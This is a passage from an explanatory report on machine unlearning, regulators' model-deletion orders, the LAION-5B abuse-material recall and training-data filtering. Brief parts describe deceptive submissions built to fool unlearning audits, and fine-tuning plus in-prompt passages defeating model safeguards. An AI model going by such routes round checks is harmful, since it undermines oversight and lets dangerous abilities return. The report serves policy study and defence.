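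All the models were image classifiers, and each request to delete particular images covered 10% of the data. The patient's few letters are a tiny fraction of the vendor's 100,000, so removing them would probably change the representations much less. The deceptive submissions were also designed to fool output checks. Zhou and colleagues argue that deceiving the internal check would be much harder and more expensive, but the rejection rates don't measure how often the check would catch a company that tried.

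The auditor needs both the old model and the new one, so the vendor has to keep a model containing the patient's data until the audit is over. Passing the audit also doesn't prove that the information is gone, since researchers have restored categories in image classifiers after unlearning was used to remove them.

### Why the weights can't prove deletion

A regulator could demand the model's weights. But Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that even the weights can't prove deletion, because training could produce the same weights with or without the patient's letter.

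Each training step applies the average of the changes that the texts in a batch would make separately. If the patient's letter would change a weight by +0.3 and another letter would change it by +0.1, the step changes it by +0.2. Two other letters that would each change the weight by +0.2 produce the same change.

Matching billions of weights at once is much harder than matching one. But there are an enormous number of possible batches to choose from, and the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware, so an auditor who repeats a step has to tolerate small differences. Thudi and colleagues matched training steps closely enough on standard models and datasets, using batches that left out the record in question.

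They compare the model to a Lego castle built from bricks lent by several friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one asks for theirs back, nobody can tell by looking at the castle whose brick is in it.

If unlearning requires only that a model's weights could have come from training without the letter, the vendor might meet that definition without changing the model. A log of the saved weights and the batches used at each step doesn't prove that the vendor trained without the letter either, because the vendor could list batches it never used. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a description of a process, and that someone outside the vendor has to audit that process.

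The argument rules out proof from the weights, but the weights can still provide evidence. If the model recites the patient's letter at length, ordinary training without the letter is not a believable explanation. Someone trying to imitate the letter's effect would also have to use the letter to find suitable batches, so the resulting model could still carry her information. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites later work showing that an exact match is infeasible under certain conditions, but leaves open how likely an approximate match is.

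### Auditing the process

For the vendor's model, the simplest way to audit the process is to repeat it. The base model is public, and the fine-tuning takes about eight hours on one chip. A regulator could remove the patient's letters from the dataset, choose the random order of the rest, and either run the fine-tuning or watch the vendor do it. The vendor could then release the retrained model. Repeating the fine-tuning gives much better assurance than any test on the finished model, but the regulator has to handle other patients' letters, and few regulators could afford to repeat the training of a large base model.

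Cryptography could let a company prove that it retrained correctly without showing anyone the data. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *zkUnlearner* uses such proofs as follows:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its dataset, a code that reveals nothing about the contents but prevents the company from changing them later.
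2. When a request arrives, it flips a hidden switch that removes the record from every training calculation.
3. It retrains the model from scratch. A verifiable random function picks the batches, so the company can't choose convenient ones.
4. It publishes a commitment to the new model, with a proof that it followed the procedure.

The random batches are a response to Thudi and colleagues' argument. The company can also prove whether any remaining record would change the weights in nearly the same way as the deleted one. But the company may not be able to remove such a record, because it could belong to somebody else, and the paper doesn't solve that problem.

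The method works only for very small models so far. The researchers tested it on an ordinary computer, using a neural network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. Setup took 8.9 seconds, proving one training step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds. Checking takes the same time however long the training was, but each extra training step makes the proof take longer to produce.

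That network has about 40 weights, while the vendor's model has 8 billion. Three passes through 100,000 letters in batches of 50 take 6,000 steps, which would take about an hour and a half to prove for the small network. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the vendor's model would take about 36,000 years on the same computer. This estimate is crude because much of the small network's proving time comes from the commitments rather than the training. Still, the method is far from practical for a language model.

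Another option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that signs a record of which program it ran on which data. It should be much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and something still has to stop the company from choosing the batches.

A valid proof would show that the new model came from the committed dataset with the patient's record removed. The proof would still be valid if the dataset contained a second copy of her letter under a different reference number.

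### What no check can show

Each of these checks examines a particular model or training run, so none can show that the vendor has no other copy of the old model or the letters, for example in a backup or on an employee's laptop. *zkUnlearner* concedes that no technical protocol can stop a company with direct access to the data from secretly passing it to someone else.

An audit also doesn't show that anyone is using the model that passed. Zhou and colleagues' method doesn't cover this question. If the hospitals run their own copies, a regulator can hash the file it audited and compare the result with the hash of the file on each hospital's computers. This is harder when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because users see only the outputs and the company could switch models after the audit.

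A test result for one model also does not apply to models that other companies made from it. Someone would have to test the hospitals' student model separately, and the software firm has no letters to test it with unless the patient or the clinic supplies them.

The company's word may be the only evidence that unknown copies are gone, so a regulator can also require the company to certify the deletion in writing and penalise it if the certification is false.

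## What regulators have ordered, and how far the orders reached

Unlike the patient, a regulator can demand documents from the companies in a chain, and in some countries it can order a company to destroy a model because of the data that went into it. Regulators in the United States and South Korea have issued several of these model deletion orders. The main cases began with press reports or official investigations, not with one person's deletion request, and several cover millions of people. They are therefore a good guide to how far deletion reaches when a regulator demands it.

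### The first model deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, acts against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In 2019 it ordered the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica to destroy data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of them friends of people who had taken a personality quiz. The order also covered any algorithms that originated from the data "in whole or in part". Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy the year before, so the order probably changed little in practice. But its wording set a strict rule that a model must be destroyed if any of its data was unlawful.

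In 2021 the FTC applied a similar rule to a working business, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. Everalbum extracted faces from users' photos, combined them with public datasets, and used the results to develop facial recognition services for other companies. The settlement required it to delete the models and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The company said that by then its newest model used no Ever photos. The order could remove the older models, but not the customers or experience Everalbum had gained from them.

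Over the next few years the FTC also required WW (formerly Weight Watchers), the education platform Edmodo, the doorbell camera company Ring and the antivirus company Avast to delete models or algorithms derived from improperly obtained data.

The settlement with Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, went further by addressing material held by third parties. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Two other companies helped it create a database with tens of thousands of images. Under the settlement, announced in December 2023, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same.

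That is more than Article 19 of the GDPR requires, which only makes a company tell recipients what it has erased. But the order relied on Rite Aid to manage its vendors, and the FTC's complaint alleged that Rite Aid had done this badly, carrying out many of its vendor security assessments orally with no documents to back them up. The FTC tried to compensate by requiring outside assessments of Rite Aid's security programme and a yearly certificate from its chief executive. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy proceedings when it settled, though, and it closed its last stores in October 2025. There may be nobody left at Rite Aid to pursue a vendor that kept a copy of the images.

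### Kakao Pay, Alipay and Apple

In the Korean case, which resembles the clinic's chain, one company had the data, a second built a model from it, and a third used the model's outputs.

Kakao Pay is a mobile payment service that people in Korea can link to their Apple accounts. Alipay, a Chinese payment company, built a model for Apple that gave each Kakao Pay user a "non-sufficient funds" (NSF) score, which estimated whether the user was likely to have enough money for a purchase. Apple used the score to decide whether to approve a payment and whether to bill purchases one at a time or together.

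Korea's privacy regulator is the Personal Information Protection Commission. PIPC (2025) describes two stages in the flow of data:

- **Building the model.** Between April and July 2018, Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on about 16 million users, three times over. The 24 types of data included hashed phone numbers and email addresses, the date each person joined, their balance, and how many top-ups, payments and transfers they had made in the past seven days.
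- **Running the model.** From 27 June 2019 to 21 May 2024, Kakao Pay sent its users' data every day, covering about 40 million people in total. Alipay calculated their scores and kept updating the model with the new data.

Fewer than 20% of these users had registered Kakao Pay as a payment method with Apple. Kakao Pay sent everyone's data anyway, including that of Android users, who had no Apple purchases for the score to predict.

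In January 2025, PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) for sending the data without proper consent. It fined Apple 2.4 billion won for not telling users that Alipay was processing their data abroad. It ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model but didn't fine it.

This order went directly to the company that held the model, so it didn't depend on Kakao Pay or Apple to pass it on. In the clinic's chain, the equivalent would be a regulator writing to the vendor itself.

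Kakao Pay challenged its penalties in court. It argued that Alipay was only its contractor, so it didn't need the consent required for giving data to a third party. On 11 June 2026, the Seoul Administrative Court rejected all its claims. Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reports that the court regarded Alipay as Apple's contractor, so by sending data to Alipay, Kakao Pay had given it to Apple. According to Sung (2026), in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, the court also held that users' agreement to identity checks and billing wasn't specific and clear consent to scoring.

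The court also treated the 24 types of data and the score as the same information in substance, as 박 (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. This matters for deletion because companies further down a chain often hold only something calculated from the data. On the court's reasoning, the rules on somebody's balance and payment history still apply to a single number calculated from them. However, the court was interpreting Korean law on consent and did not decide whether a trained model contains personal data.

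The court also did not decide whether PIPC could make Alipay destroy the model, because Kakao Pay was contesting only the measures against itself. Kakao Pay appealed on 24 June, according to 손 (2026) in *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"…과징금 59억 판결에 항소*. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Kang (2026) reports in *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized* that Korea's financial regulator has notified Kakao Pay of a separate fine of about 13 billion won, and that the police are investigating possible breaches of the credit information law.

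If Kakao Pay wins its appeal, the case against the transfer fails and the government can repay the fine. But if Alipay has already destroyed the model, nobody can restore it. A regulator could avoid this by requiring a company to stop using a model and seal it until the courts have finished, though the model would then exist for longer.

### Whether Alipay destroyed the model

PIPC doesn't appear to have confirmed publicly that Alipay complied. It does check its orders, and has published two reviews since January 2025.

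In December 2025 the regulator reviewed 108 measures with deadlines between October 2024 and June 2025, including orders, recommendations and publication requirements, according to MLex. It counted 103 (95.3%) as successful. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) shows that this total includes companies that had only submitted a plan. The named successes included Meta, which had removed advertising options based on sensitive data, and 12 insurers that had changed their consent screens, but not Alipay.

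The second review, in May 2026, found that companies and public bodies had carried out 211 of 222 measures imposed in the second half of 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission* reports that 175 of the 222 concerned security, 22 involved supervision of staff, national identity numbers or reporting breaches, and 25 were in an "other" category. PIPC inspected two companies on site, both of which had suffered large data leaks. Alipay was again not named, which is unsurprising because its order dated from January 2025.

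A 95% success rate is therefore weak evidence about Alipay. Most of these measures were changes an inspector can see, such as a new consent screen or firewall setting. To confirm that a model has been deleted, an inspector has to establish that no copy remains on any server, and the servers may be in another country.

It is also unclear how much the order covered. When PIPC announced it, the commission didn't say what should happen to the scores that Apple had already received, or to any other model that Alipay might have built from the same data. Asia Business Daily's *Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of 'Personal Information'* reports that in January 2025 an official gave one reason for the size of Kakao Pay's fine as the fact that the data hadn't leaked beyond Alipay and Apple. That is more than the public knows about most data-sharing chains, and it came from an investigator with legal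 powers, but the investigators' evidence had gaps. *Apple Called Before the Personal Information Protection Commission*, an opinion column in Asia Business Daily, quotes minutes in which Apple's lawyer explained that the company couldn't find emails or supporting documents because many of the people responsible had left.

The order may have mattered less to users than it sounds. The score depended on recent balances and payments, which Kakao Pay had stopped sending eight months earlier, so Alipay could no longer produce up-to-date scores. Destroying the model would still have stopped Alipay from adapting it for customers of other payment services. The order also showed other companies that they could lose what they had built.

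### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014, Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for photos. The companies had no business relationship, but OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing and signed no formal agreement, and OkCupid did not restrict how Clarifai could use the data. OkCupid's privacy policy ruled out such sharing unless the company told users and let them opt out, and it did neither.

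The *New York Times* reported on the photos in 2019. When users asked, OkCupid denied that it had released their information to Clarifai. The FTC investigated and had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information. The FTC announced a settlement on 30 March 2026, more than eleven years after the transfer.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) binds OkCupid and Match Group Americas, an affiliate that provides services to it. For 20 years, they may not misrepresent how OkCupid collects, uses, shares or deletes personal information. They must file a sworn compliance report after one year and create certain records for ten years. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

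The order doesn't require anyone to delete anything. Unlike Rite Aid, which had to ask its vendors to delete photos, OkCupid doesn't have to ask Clarifai to do so. It also doesn't have to notify the people in the photos. Clarifai isn't a party to the order, and the FTC didn't accuse it of wrongdoing.

Clarifai deleted the data anyway, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. On 16 April, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and hadn't shared the data with third parties.

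Reuters saw the certificate, but there is no public sign that the FTC or anyone else inspected Clarifai's systems. The certificate is somewhat credible because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is generally a crime. The assurance about the models is less so, because Clarifai gave it to a politician's office, which has no power to search a company's servers, and the law on false statements covers statements to Congress more narrowly.

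Clarifai may well have deleted the photos and models, and it had good reason to once the case became public. But nobody outside the company can be confident that it did, and an OkCupid user who wanted proof could ask only Clarifai.

### What almost twelve years of use leaves unknown

Clarifai didn't answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Those answers would help establish who else might still have something made from the photos.

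Clarifai said it hadn't shared the data, but that assurance may not cover the models trained on the photos. The company sells facial recognition and has had contracts with the US military. If it had supplied a model to run on a customer's computers, deleting Clarifai's copy wouldn't remove the customer's. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the models still exist elsewhere, as licensed copies or in models derived from them.

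Clarifai could also have used an early model to build later ones. Suppose a developer trained a model on OkCupid photos to estimate people's ages, used it to label 100 million other photos, and trained a second model only on those. The OkCupid photos would have influenced the second model only through the first model's labels. Whether the second model was "trained on the data" depends on how the company reads the phrase. There is no public evidence that Clarifai did this, but its assurance to Trahan's office, as reported, doesn't rule it out.

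Deletion can make these questions harder to answer. Once Clarifai deleted its OkCupid models, an outsider could no longer check whether a customer's model was built from them by comparing the weights. Testing a surviving model for traces of the photos would now require getting the same photos from OkCupid, if it still has them after twelve years.

A regulator that wants deletion to reach the whole chain should therefore trace the models before it has them destroyed. It could require the company to list every model trained on the data, every model made from those, and every customer that received one. It could then have an independent auditor keep a sealed copy of each parent model until the descendants have been checked. These would contain whatever the models had learned from people's photos, so the auditor would need a deadline for destroying the copies.

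### Signs that the FTC is retreating

On the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deleting data and deleting algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the FTC might stop ordering them.

*FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Venable, describes the settlement as the first privacy case under the FTC's general ban on deceptive practices since Andrew Ferguson became chair. It notes that many earlier orders required companies to run a privacy programme or notify the people affected, and that this one requires neither. Venable suggests that the agency may now be tailoring its privacy settlements in a way that earlier commissions didn't.

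The OkCupid case is weaker evidence that the FTC is retreating from model deletion specifically, because OkCupid had no model to delete and the FTC hadn't accused the company that did. But the FTC didn't use the precedent from its Rite Aid settlement for making one company direct others to delete models. That omission and Meador's remark make a retreat look likely, though one settlement and one comment don't establish a policy.

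Even if the models are gone, as Clarifai says, a voluntary deletion comes with fewer safeguards than an ordered one. The FTC can demand sworn reports from OkCupid within 14 days and question its staff about compliance. It has no such rights over Clarifai under this order, and Clarifai wouldn't have broken an order if it turned out to have kept a model. The next company to receive data this way may decide to keep its models, particularly if no member of Congress is asking about them.

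### Europe

European regulators can order a company to erase a model, as the EDPB confirmed in its 2024 opinion, but there doesn't seem to be a public decision in which one has done so. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, wrote in 2025 for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that European authorities had so far focused on the underlying data. An order could have gone unnoticed, because Europe has dozens of data protection authorities, which publish in many languages and don't publish everything.

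The closest case may be X's chatbot, Grok. In August 2024, the Irish authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train it. X agreed to stop using posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, and the authority ended the proceedings when X made the commitment permanent. The agreement didn't require X to destroy a model.

Ordering a company to delete data, even from a database, can achieve little if the company is abroad. Clearview AI, a US company, built a face search engine from billions of web photos. In 2022, the French authority fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in France. The next year, the authority added a €5.2 million penalty because Clearview hadn't shown that it had complied. A European regulator that ordered an overseas company to destroy a model could meet the same resistance, and would find it harder to tell whether the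 company had obeyed.

### Whether any unlawful data should condemn a model

Under the "in whole or in part" rule, a company loses its model whether the unlawful data made up all of the training set or a tiny part of it. Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that this can be grossly disproportionate, because the rule ignores how much the data contributed to the company's gains or to any continuing harm.

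Suppose a company trains a facial recognition model on three billion photos, and three million of them came from a dating site without permission. They make up 0.1% of the training set. A model's error often falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, so a simple estimate of what those photos are worth is

error = c × D^(−0.3)

Here D is the number of photos and c is a constant. The exponent varies from task to task, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Removing the three million photos would have these effects on training sets of different sizes:

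| Photos in the training set | Share from the dating site | Increase in error without them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 75% | 52% |
| 30 million | 10% | 3.2% |
| 300 million | 1% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 0.1% | 0.03% |

With three billion photos, no customer would notice the difference, yet the rule would require destroying the model. The problem is worse for large language models, because almost any dataset collected from the web contains something the developer had no right to use. A regulator that applied the rule literally could order nearly every such model destroyed, and then its replacement too when somebody found another unlawful record.

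The estimate treats every photo as equally useful, which could be badly wrong. OkCupid's photos came with demographic information, which would make them more valuable for training a system to estimate age or race. A company could measure the photos' contribution by training a second model without them, but it could then lawfully use that model in place of the first.

The top row of the table is the best argument against judging a company by the share of its data that the transferred photos make up today. Three million photos was a large collection in 2014, when Facebook trained DeepFace, one of the leading face recognition systems of the time, on 4.4 million. A start-up that got three million photos for free could have built a competitive product, won customers and used the revenue to collect billions more. Years later, it could truthfully say that the original photos were 0.1% of its data.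 If the penalty were based on that share, it would shrink the longer the company kept the transfer secret.

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued for model deletion in 2021 on the grounds that a company that collects data illegally shouldn't profit from the data or from any algorithm it develops with it. If the company only has to delete the data, it can keep the model it trained and lose only files it no longer needs.

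The example can be extended to test a weaker rule. Suppose the company would have had to pay $1 per photo for a licence, so it saved $3 million. Its model has earned $50 million in profit, and a regulator takes 0.1% of that to match the unlawful share, which is $50,000. If regulators catch one violator in ten, then

penalty needed to deter = saving ÷ chance of getting caught = $3 million ÷ 0.1 = $30 million

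The share-based penalty is 600 times too small. A company that looked only at the money would take the photos every time.

But model deletion isn't well matched to the gain either, because the size of the penalty depends mostly on how expensive the model was to train. The company keeps its code and the other 2.997 billion photos, so its main losses are the cost of retraining and any sales it misses in the meantime. If retraining costs $1 million and it loses few sales, the penalty is far too small to deter it. If retraining costs $490 million, as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the penalty is 16 times larger than necessary.

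A fine would be a better deterrent, because a regulator can set it according to the gain and the chance of detection. Regulators could then reserve model deletion for models that reveal people's data or do some other continuing harm. Regulators in Korea and Europe can fine companies, but the FTC couldn't fine OkCupid because it has no power to impose penalties for the violations in that case. If the FTC gives up model deletion without gaining that power, an American company that trains on improperly obtained data may keep nearly everything it gained. The case for the strict rule is therefore stronger in the United States than in Korea or the EU.

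Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy, but he wants courts and agencies to first weigh the factors that courts traditionally consider before granting such orders, including how much the company knew, how the hardship to each side compares, and whether a narrower remedy would work. Alipay's model would probably still have to be deleted. It learned from the payment records of millions of people who had not agreed to scoring, most of whom had no connection to Apple, and a court would have trouble finding any part worth saving. The model trained on three billion photos would probably not be deleted, but its developer might have to pay a large fine and leave the photos out of the next version.

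At present, approximate unlearning may only hide the influence of three million photos, not remove it, and a regulator would struggle to tell the difference. If it reliably removed that influence, there would be little reason to destroy the whole model. Until it does, the realistic alternative to immediate destruction is to give the company a deadline for retraining without the photos and require it to destroy the old model when the new one is ready.

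### The effect on companies further down the chain

Destroying a model also affects customers who had no part in the violation. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, legal scholar Christina Lee argues that AI systems depend on supply chains involving many companies, and that destroying a model in one part of the chain burdens innocent parties elsewhere.

Suppose a regulator finds that the vendor in the clinic's chain trained on patients' letters unlawfully and orders it to destroy its model. If the order stops there, the patients are only partly protected, because the software firm and the hospitals keep models that may contain their data, and the firm keeps selling a product built on the violation. If the order extends to every derived model, hospitals that did nothing wrong lose the software their doctors use to write letters.

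The real cases are a weak test of Lee's objection, because the model holders weren't unsuspecting customers. Alipay told Kakao Pay what form to send the data in, and Clarifai asked for OkCupid's photos and received them without a contract. Neither regulator ordered an ordinary customer to give up a model it had bought in good faith. Rite Aid's vendors may have come closest, depending on how much they knew about how Rite Aid had collected the images.

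If every innocent company were protected, a developer could set up a separate company to buy its model before a regulator acted, and the buyer could claim it knew nothing. Customers would also have less reason to ask where a model's data came from, since not knowing would protect them. It is fairer to distinguish between a firm that made proper checks and was misled, and one that never asked. The first should get more time to replace the model and be able to recover its costs from the supplier, if the supplier is still solvent.

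The time needed depends on the model. By the earlier estimates, the vendor could repeat its fine-tuning for $16 and the software firm could rebuild its student for less than $400. A regulator could reasonably order both to do this work within weeks and let the hospitals run the old model behind a filter while they test the new one. If the firm had spent $50 million building on the vendor's model, the same deadline might put it out of business, and the regulator would need much stronger evidence that the firm's model exposes patients before insisting on that deadline.

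## What this means for dangerous training data

In each of those cases, the regulator could name the companies that held the data. That is often impossible with public data that people want to withdraw because a model trained on it could help someone do serious harm. The best-documented recall of this kind involves LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web.

### The recall of LAION-5B

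LAION, a German nonprofit, released the dataset in 2022 for research. It contains links to images rather than the images themselves, so anyone who trains a model on it has to download the images first.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), mainly by using hashes of known abuse images so that nobody had to look at the pictures. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that he found 3,226 suspected images, and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION learned of the findings from the press a day before the report came out and withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023.

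LAION asked everyone with a copy of the dataset to delete it or remove the suspected material themselves. Over the following months, child protection organisations in Britain and Canada gave LAION 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and web addresses (LAION, 2024). LAION had hashed the images in its dataset in early 2023 for a security study, so it could look for matches without opening any links. With Thiel's list included, it found 2,236 matches, among them the 1,008 confirmed ones. Most of the other 1,228 were probably dead links.

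LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound, but that count includes only exact copies of material the organisations already knew about. LAION had filtered the dataset for abuse material before releasing it, and its filters missed all of these links.

On 30 August 2024, LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset with about 5.5 billion links. The recall also addressed some ordinary privacy problems. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found personal photos of Australian and Brazilian children in the dataset. LAION removed all 399 links the group had reported by then, though it could confirm only some of them as private.

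Anyone who still has the old dataset can clean it by deleting every link that isn't in the new one. LAION removed at least 65 million other links at the same time, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which 2,236 led to suspected abuse images. A blocklist of people who have asked for deletion could similarly reveal who they are, and hiding the sensitive entries among many others is a good way to reduce that risk.

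### Copies of the dataset

Removing a link doesn't affect images already downloaded. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop people sharing it, when no central authority hosts the data. LAION could ask people to delete their copies but couldn't check whether they had. In its account of the recall, LAION doesn't say how many did.

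Earlier withdrawals give reason to doubt that everyone complied. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites research showing that several withdrawn datasets kept circulating as derivative copies and that researchers used them in peer-reviewed work.

In 2025, a similar problem came to light in NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the charity knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. The website offering it removed those images after the charity sent a notice.

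By then, more than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. The charity looked at 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier. A recall notice sent only to people who had downloaded the images would therefore have missed many of the people using the classifier.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

LAION-5B also persists in models trained on it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) lists Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen among the image generators whose developers disclosed training on parts of it. LAION had advised against using the dataset in products without careful checks. It is harder to tell which current models depend on it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Stability AI, which developed several versions of Stable Diffusion, described the training data for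 a 2024 version only as varied, including "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data".

The AI company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 with funding from Stability AI, and anyone could download the weights. Thiel recommended withdrawing the model. According to Fortune (2023), he also wanted people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them.

The model stayed online for eight months after LAION withdrew the data. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people downloaded it from Hugging Face more than six million times in one month of 2024, which made it the most popular image generator on the site. It disappeared in late August. According to the article, Hugging Face said it hadn't removed the model. Runway had removed it, and ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator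 training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called this a planned deprecation, the routine retirement of old software.

By then it was too late to recall the copies. Another model-sharing site still offered the original and hundreds of derived models. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) in November 2024, the child-safety nonprofit Thorn reported that people still used models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than any others to make abuse imagery. Other users have since put the model back on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one copy as a mirror with no connection to Runway, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes another as an archival re-upload.

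A safer successor didn't replace the older version either. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 on data filtered to remove sexual images, and users protested. According to The Decoder, chief executive Emad Mostaque replied that they could add such content by fine-tuning, and that no critic could explain why a company should publish a model trained on both sexual images and images of children. Almost two years later, people were still downloading the older version millions of times a month.

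Models trained on LAION-5B aren't all equally implicated. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) criticises the developers of PLIP, a model for analysing medical images, for using 32,000 images from the dataset without rigorously filtering out abuse material. If they had picked those images at random, the expected number of suspected ones would be

32,000 × 2,236 ÷ 5.8 billion ≈ 0.012

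The estimated chance that PLIP's training data included even one abuse image is about 1%, and the true chance is probably lower because its developers were looking for medical images. A lineage record would still connect PLIP to LAION-5B, so a recall of every model derived from that dataset would remove a medical tool that was almost certainly never trained on an abuse image.

### How dangerous data differs from private data

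Abuse images are both private and dangerous. Each copy of a real child's image harms that child further, so removing the links was worthwhile even if other copies survive. The ability to generate new abuse images is harder to remove, because one surviving copy of a model keeps it available. That ability may not even depend on abuse images in the training data. Before Thiel's report, according to Fortune, researchers thought generators were combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photos of children. His findings don't rule that out. Cretu (2025) found that current tools can't detect every image of a child in a training set, and that leaving in even a small portion of them can defeat the purpose of filtering.

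Research that could help someone make a biological weapon is further still from the patient's letters:

| | Private data | Dangerous data |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In a few records about one person | In many papers, textbooks and databases |
| What one remaining copy can do | Expose that person to whoever sees it | Cause a disaster, if the wrong person has it |
| Who has to cooperate | Mostly companies with a legal duty | Everyone who has it, including people who want to misuse it |
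| What counts as success | The model behaves as if it never used the records | The model can't help with the dangerous task |

Suppose 50 papers describe a hazardous laboratory method and a journal withdraws one of them. A developer that retrains its model without that paper has achieved exact unlearning, but the model can still learn the method from the other 49. To change what the model can learn, the developer would have to remove the whole subject from the training data, which means deciding which material belongs to that subject and which is ordinary biology.

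In the earlier example with 39 recipients, missing only one would be a good result for the patient, but one recipient who keeps dangerous data may be enough to cause harm. Even if each link works 99% of the time, there is about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one of the 39. Public datasets require even more reliable compliance. If 1,000 people have downloaded one, each would have to comply with probability 0.95^(1/1000), or 99.995%, to give a 95% chance that no copy survives.

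Even that is optimistic, because it treats failures as accidents. Somebody who plans to misuse the data has the strongest reason to ignore a recall, and can learn from the announcement which data is worth having. LAION could hide 2,236 links among millions of others. A laboratory that recalled one hazardous dataset could not do the same unless it also withdrew a lot of harmless data.

Dangerous data is easier to deal with in one respect, because the developer can test whether the model has the dangerous ability. It doesn't have to prove that a particular record is gone, which membership inference can rarely do. But a negative result doesn't prove that the ability is absent, because a better prompt or some fine-tuning might still bring it out.

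### Filtering before training

If a recall can't reach everyone, developers can try to keep the data out of the model in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Their filter had two stages:

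1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then searched every training document for those terms and flagged any that contained at least two. About 92% of documents passed.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which ones were about the hazardous subject and which were ordinary biology.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Another version used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. The two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

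O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions. These were easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

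The filtered models also held up much better under later training. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on harmful text, while the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly broke the best of the earlier safeguards but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge. This is a clear advantage over approximate unlearning, which harmless fine-tuning can partly undo. Lee, Foote and colleagues made removal more durable by distilling an unlearned model into a new student model, but they used smaller models.

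Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information it gets later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking, one of the earlier safeguards, stopped this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and passages in the prompt. The researchers argue that a model which needs to look up hazardous information may not help an attacker much, since the attacker could have looked it up too. That argument is more convincing for the models in the study than for a current model that can work through a long technical problem.

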